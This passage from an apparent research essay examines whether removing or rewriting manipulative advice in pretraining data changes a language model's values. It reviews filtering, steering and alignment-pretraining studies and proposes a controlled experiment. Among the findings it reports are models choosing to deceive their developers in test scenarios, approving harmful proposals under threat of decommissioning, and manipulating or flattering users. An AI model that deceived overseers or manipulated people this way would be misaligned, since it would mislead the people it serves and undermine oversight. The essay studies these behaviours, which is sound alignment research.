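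The moral lessons are relevant to whether criticism of manipulation would protect a model. Maini and colleagues think the lessons helped their model begin to internalise principles. But the lessons came from the refusal dialogues, so they may simply have given the model more practice in recognising requests to refuse. The tests measured whether the model complied with harmful requests, and a model that refused all of them could still mislead a house buyer.

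Rewriting would nonetheless suit manipulative advice well. It would keep the information in a passage but reverse the attitude, turning text from the left-hand column of the opening table into something like the text in the right-hand column. However, the classifier would first have to find the advice.

### How the classifier would score a polite tip

The scoring instructions are unclear on how to score the tip about the second bidder. Its language is respectful and it mentions no crime, which suggests a 0. A scorer who read it as financial advice without a disclaimer would choose 2, and one who counted lying to a buyer as a harmful action could justify 5. The tip about waiting three days to answer a new partner would almost certainly get 0. So would the tip about playing two deputies against each other, unless the scorer considered the harm it would do and not just its wording.

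The classifier's design only slightly raises the chance of a higher score. It takes the larger of two scores, one from a language model following the instructions and one from a smaller model trained on labelled examples. The harmful examples added to the smaller model's training data came from the forum 4chan, a collection of toxic statements about minorities and a set of abusive comments. These would teach it much more about hostility than about polite deception.

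The instructions for writing refusals list fraud and deception among the harms to cover, but only documents scored 4 or 5 reach that stage. Most polite manipulative advice would therefore stay in the "safest" text unchanged. The poor result of training on that text alone is weak evidence about the effect of removing the advice.

### When bad text makes correction easier

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model benefits from seeing bad text. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus enough 4chan text to make up between 0% and 25% of the mix. They trained each version twice.

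Their reasoning starts from how a network stores concepts. Roughly, each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and there are more concepts than independent directions, so some have to overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is its greatest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

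If a concept's entanglement is 0, a developer can suppress it without disturbing the others, but if it is near 1, suppressing the concept also suppresses something else. In a tiny artificial network, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and they became less entangled as the researchers added examples.

Something similar seemed to happen in the real models. Simple classifiers that read the internal activity of the model trained with 25% 4chan data were about one percentage point better, on average, at telling toxic statements from harmless ones. More importantly for steering, a few parts of that network had come to separate the two especially well.

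The next table compares the toxicity of what the models wrote, on a scale from 0 to 100, with and without various corrections.

| Correction | Cleaned web text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

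Without correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the other model. With any of the corrections it was less toxic, though the difference was small after fine-tuning on examples. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, steering became less effective again. Strong steering, which produced the figure of 2.6, also damaged the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text more than it damaged the other model's. Weak steering did almost no such damage to either model.

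Perspective, which scored the toxicity, is poor at detecting harm in polite language. The "clean" text came from C4, where Mendu and colleagues found that 2.1% of pages promote some harm, so the comparison is between a model trained on a little toxic text and one trained on a lot.

If manipulation works the same way, a model trained on few examples of it may be harder to steer away from it. The model's internal representation of manipulation might overlap with that of ordinary persuasion, so training it not to pressure people could also make it worse at giving honest recommendations. Filtering might lower the rate of manipulation in the base model but raise it in the finished assistant, which would be the opposite of what the causal claim predicts.

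However, removing manipulative advice would not leave a model without a clear concept of manipulation, because novels, court reports and complaints about estate agents could still give it one. The 4chan experiment added toxic text, so it is uncertain whether text that describes or condemns a behaviour also makes that behaviour easier to correct. If it does, a developer could remove text that endorses manipulation and still have a model that is easy to correct. Li and colleagues leave open whether their result extends beyond toxicity.

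### When to introduce the safety data

Maini and colleagues changed the text from the first token onwards. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of model and the same materials but varied when the changes began. The researchers trained each model only on safe text until they added the rewritten text, refusals and, in one set of runs, warning tags. They added these at the start, after 20% of the 600 billion tokens, after 60%, or never.

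With ordinary sampling, the base models that began the safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe, as Maini and colleagues would have predicted. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the two studies share several authors, the classifier and the data. After the mathematics fine-tuning, starting the safety data at around 20% worked best.

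With SafeBeam, starting the safety data at the very beginning of pretraining usually worked best. Models that had seen the tags from the beginning also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in their internal activity. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a tag takes a long time to become a reliable signal, while models may learn refusals and explanations better once they have a basic grasp of language and the world. An earlier start also meant more safety data in total, but quantity alone does not explain the pattern, because the safest models were often not the ones with the most safety data.

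The timing results suggest that two developers could remove or rewrite the same manipulative advice at different stages of training and get assistants that behave differently. An experiment that applied a filter only during midtraining, to save money, might not show what the filter would do if it ran throughout training.

### Tags that the conversation cannot change

A tag helps only while it influences the model. The tags in the 2023 experiments sit in the same stream as the text, so a long or hostile prompt can outweigh them. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem with a formula like the one for a mixture of personas, except that the model averages over features of the coming text, such as its source or tone. Each feature's weight depends on the preceding text, so whoever writes that text influences the weights. In the invented office feud, this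 is how the conversation brought the schemer back.

Castillo and colleagues therefore pretrained a model, Mancelle-3B, that receives 844 features through a separate channel instead of two tags. The researchers derived the features from a sparse autoencoder and described them in plain language. The part of the network that generates text can read this channel but cannot alter it. Mancelle-3B followed its feature settings more strongly than comparable open models followed prompts or steering, and it continued to follow them under hostile prompts that defeated those methods. When nobody sets the features, the model predicts them from the text so far, so the context influences its output again.

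A developer could use such a channel against manipulation if some combination of the features described manipulation well. The model would still be able to manipulate, because conditional training keeps the unwanted text in the training data. If the model were honest only while the developer kept a setting on, that would show that the developer can control its outputs, but not how it would behave with the setting off.

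### Knowledge, propensity and where manipulation falls

Filtering has worked much better for technical knowledge than for toxicity. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models had little knowledge of the topic and no loss of general ability. They resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge, on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. The models could still use the information if it appeared in the prompt.

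O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from Maini and colleagues and found that filtering for general harm did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. They speculate that the difference comes from the distinction between knowledge and propensity. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never reads them cannot easily work it out. Being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, and a model can learn what it needs from almost anywhere in its training data. This explanation fits both sets of results.

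Removing individual tokens from pretraining data is a possible mechanism. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this on medical knowledge in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removing medical tokens and leaving the rest of each document in place. Their largest model ended up about as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to using only about 30 times less.

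Filtering did not make this model harder to control. After the same short training in refusing health questions, it refused new ones about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests any more often. Rathi and Radford think this was because it only had to detect unfamiliar words. They think toxicity is different because the words in a toxic sentence also appear in harmless training text.

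By that reasoning, manipulation resembles toxicity. The words *bidder*, *offer* and *four o'clock* also appear in honest accounts of house sales, so a model cannot recognise the trick by its vocabulary. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to filtering for a model's character and for misalignment, but they did not test this, and their own explanation of why toxicity differs is a reason to doubt it.

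Some manipulative advice counts as knowledge. A week-by-week script for a romance fraud contains details that a model might not invent, so filtering out such scripts could make it worse at producing one. But a model can rebuild most of what Greene teaches from ordinary social knowledge. It can learn from an honest article about auctions that buyers hurry when they have rivals, and from novels that people can lie. A model selling a house could combine the two and invent a rival buyer without having read that tip. Its willingness to do so is a propensity, which isn't contained in any small set of documents.

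If this is right, filtering cannot make a model unable to manipulate. The causal claim requires only that the model manipulate less often when nobody has asked it to. The toxicity results give that claim some support, at least for base models. Filtering lowered toxicity in the experiments by Korbak and colleagues, and the OLMo model trained without 4chan data was less toxic than the one trained with it until the researchers began correcting both. The unfavourable results came after corrections, or when someone asked for something harmful.

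## What would show that filtering changes values

Results on toxicity are only indirect evidence of what removing manipulative advice would do. To test this directly, researchers could pretrain several models on corpora that differ only in how that advice is treated, and give every model the same post-training. They could then check whether any difference in conduct is more than a difference in wording or know-how.

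### Four versions of the corpus

The experiment needs at least four kinds of model. The full model learns from the whole corpus, and the filtered model from the corpus without its manipulative advice. The control model learns from a corpus that keeps the manipulative advice but omits the same amount of harmless advice. For the rewritten model, a critical version replaces each manipulative passage, describing the same trick and explaining what is wrong with it.

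| Comparison | What differs | What a gap in manipulation would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Full and control | Some harmless advice is missing | Losing text has side effects of its own |
| Control and filtered | Whether the missing advice is manipulative | The manipulative advice itself matters |
| Full and rewritten | The writer's attitude to the tricks | Endorsement matters, and not just information |
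| Filtered and rewritten | Critical text about the tricks, or none | Criticism helps or harms |

Comparing the control and filtered models tests the causal claim. Comparing the full and rewritten models comes closer to testing values, because both models can learn how the tricks work. Suppose the filtered model manipulates less than the control, but the rewritten model manipulates as much as the full one. Text about the tricks would then be harmful regardless of its author's opinion of them, and training on writing by Greene's critics would do as much harm as training on Greene's own.

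Choosing which harmless advice to remove from the control model's training data is hard. Honest tips on selling a house are the closest match in topic and vocabulary, but they also show a model how to sell without lying, so removing them might make the control more manipulative. Tips on pruning roses avoid that problem but match less well. Comparing the full and control models would show whether the choice matters.

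Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used a similar design to study text about AI systems. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, midtrained them on 50 billion, and gave them all the same post-training. Before post-training, the model trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned option, such as deceiving its developers, in 45% of two-option scenarios. A model trained on data with most discussion of AI removed did so in 31%.

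However, the researchers replaced the 9.3% of pretraining documents that the filter flagged with repeats of the remaining documents, so the filtered model learned from less varied text. They didn't train a comparison model with an equal amount of unrelated text removed, so some of the 14-point difference could have come from the repetition. Minder and colleagues' method of switching off learning from chosen documents would avoid this problem, since every model could process the same batches in the same order.

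Another complication is that rewriting changes a text's style as well as its attitude. Northen and Wang (2026) dealt with a similar problem in *Teach reality, not ethics*, where they trained models on case documents about how people, ecosystems and AI depend on one another. To check whether careful prose alone improved the models' decisions, they wrote a control corpus with the same number of documents and similar length, style and reasoning, but no living systems.

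They then gave a 7-billion-parameter model 40 scenarios that tempted it to sacrifice one party's interests, although an option existed that protected everyone. The original model found that option in 22 scenarios (0.550), the model trained on the ecological documents in 33 (0.825), and the control in 17 (0.425). The control scored only about 1.1 standard errors below the original, so that difference may be chance. The two trained models differ by about four standard errors, so the choice of scenarios is unlikely to explain the gap. But each corpus had only one training run, and another pair of runs might have given a different gap.

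The equivalent control for critical rewriting would be a model trained on paraphrased advice. The language model that writes the criticism would also reword each original passage, keeping its recommendations. Both corpora would then contain machine-written text about the same tricks, but only the paraphrased corpus would recommend them.

### What classifier errors would do

A filtering experiment depends on finding the manipulative advice first. If the advice raises the rate of manipulation by five percentage points and a classifier finds 80% of it, filtering might lower the rate by four points, assuming the effect is proportional to the amount of text. But in the experiment on wrong career advice, a random 5% of the examples did as much damage as the full set. If manipulative advice works like that in pretraining, the 20% that the classifier missed could preserve the whole effect, and researchers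 would wrongly conclude that the genre is harmless.

False positives matter too. A classifier that mistakes criticism of manipulation for advice would delete text that may protect the model. It might also flag an honest tip, such as asking for slightly more than one expects to get, which would then appear in the rewritten corpus as a warning. The model could become timid about ordinary bargaining and so look less manipulative, even if its disposition to manipulate hadn't changed.

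O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more biology text than necessary, because missing a dangerous document was worse than losing a harmless one. In one version, they refilled part of the corpus with documents that their keyword list had flagged but a classifier had then cleared, which kept the amount of science similar. An experiment on manipulation could refill its corpus with honest advice on the same subjects, but removing too much would be riskier because the excess would include criticism of manipulation.

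Filtering would also take more computing power. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used less than 1% of the computing power of training, partly because a keyword list let it skip more than 90% of the documents. No word list picks out courteous manipulation, so a classifier would have to process every document, using perhaps ten times as much computing power.

Researchers would need to check the text the classifier kept as well as the text it removed. If one document in 10,000 belongs to the genre and the classifier misses a fifth of them, a random sample of 100,000 kept documents would contain about two missed ones. Sampling more heavily from documents with borderline scores, then adjusting the estimate to account for the oversampling, would be more efficient.

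### Seven tests and four outcomes

The table gives the expected result for the filtered model compared with the control. Its columns follow the earlier distinction between outputs, knowledge, dispositions and values.

| Test | Nothing changed | Only outputs changed | Only knowledge lost | Values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests for a manipulative message | Same | Fewer familiar tricks, or more refusals | Tries, but does it badly | Able to do it, but more reluctant if it would hurt someone |
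| Explaining a manipulation tactic | Same | Same, perhaps in other words | Worse | Same |
| Unasked conduct in new situations | Same | Same | Fewer elaborate tactics, as many simple lies | Less manipulation of every kind |
| Rising incentives | Same at every prize | Lower for small prizes, same for large ones | As willing, but clumsier | Needs a larger prize before it manipulates |
| A prompt that invites scheming | Same | Gap disappears | Schemes clumsily | Schemes competently, but needs a stronger invitation |
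| Later unrelated training | Still the same | Gap soon disappears | Knowledge stays missing | Most of the gap remains |
| Relearning from a few manipulative examples | Same speed | Same speed | Willingness returns quickly, skill slowly | Slower to manipulate in situations unlike the examples |

No single row is conclusive, and the outcomes can occur together. A filtered model might both lose the details of romance fraud and become less willing to deceive. The rewritten model would then be better evidence about values, because it kept most of those details.

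Testing in new situations matters because training text can change a model's behavior only on subjects close to the text. Tice and colleagues also trained a model with extra documents about misbehaving AIs. Before post-training, its rate of misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% on the questions that the documents were based on, but stayed at 40% on a separate set. Testing only the first set would have made the change look broader than it was.

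The curve introduced earlier gives a precise prediction for rising incentives. Suppose that increasing the prize lowers the threshold for manipulation from 2 to 0 and then to −2, and that filtering lowers the model's willingness from 0 to −1.

| | Small prize | Medium prize | Large prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Filtered | 5% | 27% | 73% |

As the prize grows, the gap in percentage points between the two models widens and then narrows, but the filtered model's odds of manipulating stay about 2.7 times lower. If filtering had only removed a habit that the model drops under pressure, the two models' odds would converge.

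Northen and Wang's results illustrate why a test without pressure is not enough. They asked two versions of a 27-billion-parameter model, the original and a trained one, to review 27 proposals that would cause serious ecological harm for a modest gain. Without pressure, the original declined 99% of them and the trained model 74%, so the original looked safer. When the models were told that approved financing was the only measure of performance and that they would be decommissioned if they missed their target, the original declined 16% and the trained model 72%. When they were also told to sound green but act on the numbers, the original declined 4% and the trained model 53%.

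The trained model also invented facts about the proposals and was too cautious about sound proposals more often than the original model. This part of the study had no control corpus, so other continued training might have had a similar effect. A filtered model would need the same checks, because a model that refused every hard bargain would also score well on a test for manipulation.

Direct requests are the weakest test of values because a model may refuse them out of habit. To support a claim about values, the filtered model should match the last column in several settings where it has to negotiate or give advice, since results in one setting have so far predicted little about results in another.

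### Whether the change lasts

Minder and colleagues' models kept different values after identical post-training, but developers often train a finished model further. There is a theory about what happens then. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, and compare the datasets a model has learned from to springs joined end to end. When further training disturbs the model, their formula gives

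$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2,$$

where $|D_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is how far the model moves away from that dataset's distribution. If the pretraining corpus is 1,000 times as large as the post-training set, the model moves 1,000 times as far from its post-training.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved models at successive points during fine-tuning. They trained earlier versions on later ones' answers, and later versions on earlier ones' answers. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by a small margin. In another experiment, models that had learned from more safe examples started out safer but deteriorated faster when trained on unsafe ones. This effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

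If filtering changed the tendencies that a model returns to, later training might widen the gap between the control and filtered models as the effects of post-training wore off. That would be good evidence that pretraining had caused the difference. But the formula is also a reason to expect little from filtering, because a small dataset pulls a model back only weakly. The 50 million tokens of manipulative advice in the earlier made-up example are far fewer than the roughly 4 billion tokens of example conversations that Tice and colleagues used in post-training, so both models might return to nearly the same tendencies.

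Ji and colleagues did not test their theory across all of pretraining and post-training, and they chose unsafe examples to undo safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to single examples and argues that models revert most when an example differs sharply from what the aligned model would have predicted. Researchers should therefore give every model the same later examples and repeat the test with a second set.

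The subject of the later training may matter even more. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had been trained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals and scored 60.2% on a test of moral reasoning about animals. Its score fell to 35.7% after fine-tuning on 5,000 general helpfulness examples. When it was fine-tuned on 5,000 coding examples instead, it scored 65.2%, which was not significantly different from the original 60.2%.

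Seawell and colleagues conclude that helpfulness training weakens values that coding training leaves intact. But the helpfulness data were poor, and the model's score on the test's control questions fell from 56% to 22%, so it may have become worse at answering in general. The study also had no third subject, such as mathematics, to show whether helpfulness training is unusually destructive, and no model trained without the compassion documents to show how much compassion they had added. With reinforcement learning, even the coding model's score fell to 30.3%.

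An experiment on manipulation would therefore need more than one course of unrelated training. If the gap survived training on coding but disappeared after ordinary helpfulness training, it would be of little use to a developer, since nearly every assistant gets helpfulness training.

A few contrary fine-tuning examples can also undo the effect of a large amount of text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

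The two versions discussed and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, so interviewing them would not have revealed the change. As the price premium on the charter's choice rose, the first version kept following the charter, while the second increasingly abandoned it. Most of these results come from single runs, but the reversal also appeared in smaller models and with other amounts of training text.

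Such fragility shows how easily post-training could hide the effect of a filter. If 2% of a developer's post-training examples reward persuasive half-truths, the filtered and control models might end up behaving alike. This would not prove that the first version of the model lacked the value, since training can change a real priority.

These studies added text, and the effects of removing it may last longer, because later training could undo them only by teaching the model to manipulate or by bringing out what it learned from novels and other sources. The test of relearning speed addresses this directly. Researchers would fine-tune each model on, for example, 50 deceptive replies to house buyers, and measure its behavior in salary negotiations and customer service after every ten replies.

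Slower relearning alone would not prove that filtering had changed the model's values. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a model a set of rules, including one against helping with serious harm, and then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics. Halfway through, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By the end, the rates were about equal. A version that had never learned the rule against harm showed about the same delay, so that rule did not cause it. In the filtering experiment, a comparison with the control model would guard against attributing a delay to the wrong cause.

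### Looking inside the models

Probes could help explain a difference in behaviour between the filtered and control models. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input and can, for instance, detect whether the model represents a planned reply as misleading. If probes worked equally well on both models but the filtered model misled fewer people, the difference would be less likely to come from a failure to recognise deception.

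The filtered model would almost certainly still have a direction for manipulation, so finding one would be little evidence of whether filtering had changed its values. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions linked to traits at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. One of the traits was "evil", defined as seeking to harm or manipulate people. They found usable directions after 0.22% of pretraining, and these early directions could still change the behaviour of the finished assistant.

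A better experiment would measure how hard researchers have to push. Moskvoretskii and colleagues subtract the model's average activity when it writes as a harmless character from its average when it writes as an evil one. They then add the resulting direction $v$ to the activity $h$ while the model writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the typical size of the activity and $c$ sets the strength. Because the formula adjusts for $\mu$, researchers could compare the $c$ at which the filtered and control models begin to manipulate. If the filtered model needed a stronger push, that would fit a lower willingness. It could also mean that the direction was less accurate for that model, so they should try directions taken from both models, as well as random ones. Even then, steering shows that a direction can cause manipulation, not that the model normally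 uses it.

Saved checkpoints would show when the models diverge. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) measured how readily models give in to a user's opinion at 741 checkpoints from 30 series of models. In most series, the models already gave in before post-training, but post-training largely determined which questions they gave in on most. Six finished models gave in more on some moral questions than on others. A late post-training checkpoint accounted for 85 to 98% of the variation that the model's answers without pressure left unexplained, while the base model accounted for at most 15%.

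If manipulation develops in the same way, filtering might lower the average rate in the base model, while post-training determines where the remaining manipulation occurs. Two assistants could then have the same average rate but mislead people in different situations. Huang and Cai also found that internal activity helped predict which questions would sway a model, but they caution that "readable information is not evidence of use". They used checkpoints from public models whose data, size and training methods changed together, so they can tell when a change happened but not what caused it. Comparing matched models would remove much of that uncertainty.

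Data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to training documents, usually with the influence formula given earlier. When the behaviour is a single reply, the method often picks out text with similar wording. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) therefore replace the reply with the model's activity along a chosen direction, such as the one for "evil". To check the resulting rankings, they removed the highest-ranked examples and fine-tuned the model again, which substantially reduced the trait.

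In the filtering experiment, attribution could show whether the full model's manipulation traces back to advice, novels or sales transcripts, but scale is an obstacle. The method took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, and the fastest approximation took 57 seconds. At those speeds, 100 million documents would take about 3.7 years with the method or 66 days with the approximation on the same equipment, though researchers could divide the work among many machines.

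A high rank also does not guarantee that deleting the document will help. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a small model's toxicity. Removing the 10% of documents ranked as most influential reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had reflected common function words and odd tokens in harmless text as well as toxic passages. Suppressing selected tokens instead reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

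Matlin and colleagues conclude that a ranking, an explanation of the ranking and a successful change to the data each need separate evidence. Attribution could therefore suggest what to filter, but researchers would still have to retrain the model to learn what filtering does.

### How many training runs

Suppose that the control model manipulates in 20% of 1,000 scenarios and the filtered model in 16% (invented rates). If the only uncertainty came from the choice of scenarios, the standard error of the difference would be

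$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.16 \times 0.84}{1000}} \approx 0.017,$$

or 1.7 percentage points. The four-point gap is more than twice that, so it would count as statistically significant.

The causal claim, however, is about averages over repeated training runs, which start from different random parameters and go through the documents in a different order. If the true rates of models trained on the same text have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error with one run of each kind is

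$$\sqrt{1.7^2 + 3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.6 \text{ points}.$$

The four-point gap is now smaller than its standard error. With $k$ runs of each kind, the standard error falls to $4.6/\sqrt{k}$, so an 80% chance of detecting the gap requires about 11 runs of each. Testing every model on 10,000 scenarios would only reduce that to nine, because adding scenarios doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

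The 3 points are a guess, and published results suggest the true figure could be lower or higher. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three pretraining runs of a 3-billion-parameter model, with average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Scores on a more specific grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs of models with up to 410 million parameters and found that training was mostly consistent, with a few outliers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated fine-tuning rather than pretraining and found that the variation between runs was about twice as large as the usual error from sampling questions.

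Those studies measured abilities, which might vary less than a finished assistant's rate of manipulation. If the standard deviation were only 1 point, about three runs of each kind would be enough, though too few to estimate the standard deviation well.

Each model in Tice and colleagues' study took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a processor used for AI training. The team trained each version once because of the cost, so the error bars cover different wordings of the questions but not different training runs. Eleven control models and eleven filtered ones would take 440,000 hours, and eleven of each of the four kinds would take 880,000.

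A pilot study could repeat only the midtraining, which used one eleventh of Tice and colleagues' tokens. Twenty-two such runs would take about 40,000 hours, as much as training two complete models. Removing manipulative advice at this stage would be a weak test, because all the runs would start from one pretrained model that had already learned from it. A better design would add more of the advice to half the runs and critical rewrites of it to the other half. The pilot would probably underestimate how much separately pretrained models differ, but it would show whether concentrated exposure to the advice affects how models behave when they aren't asked to manipulate. If that exposure had no effect, the much smaller amount of advice in an ordinary corpus would be unlikely to have an effect large enough for 22 full runs to detect.
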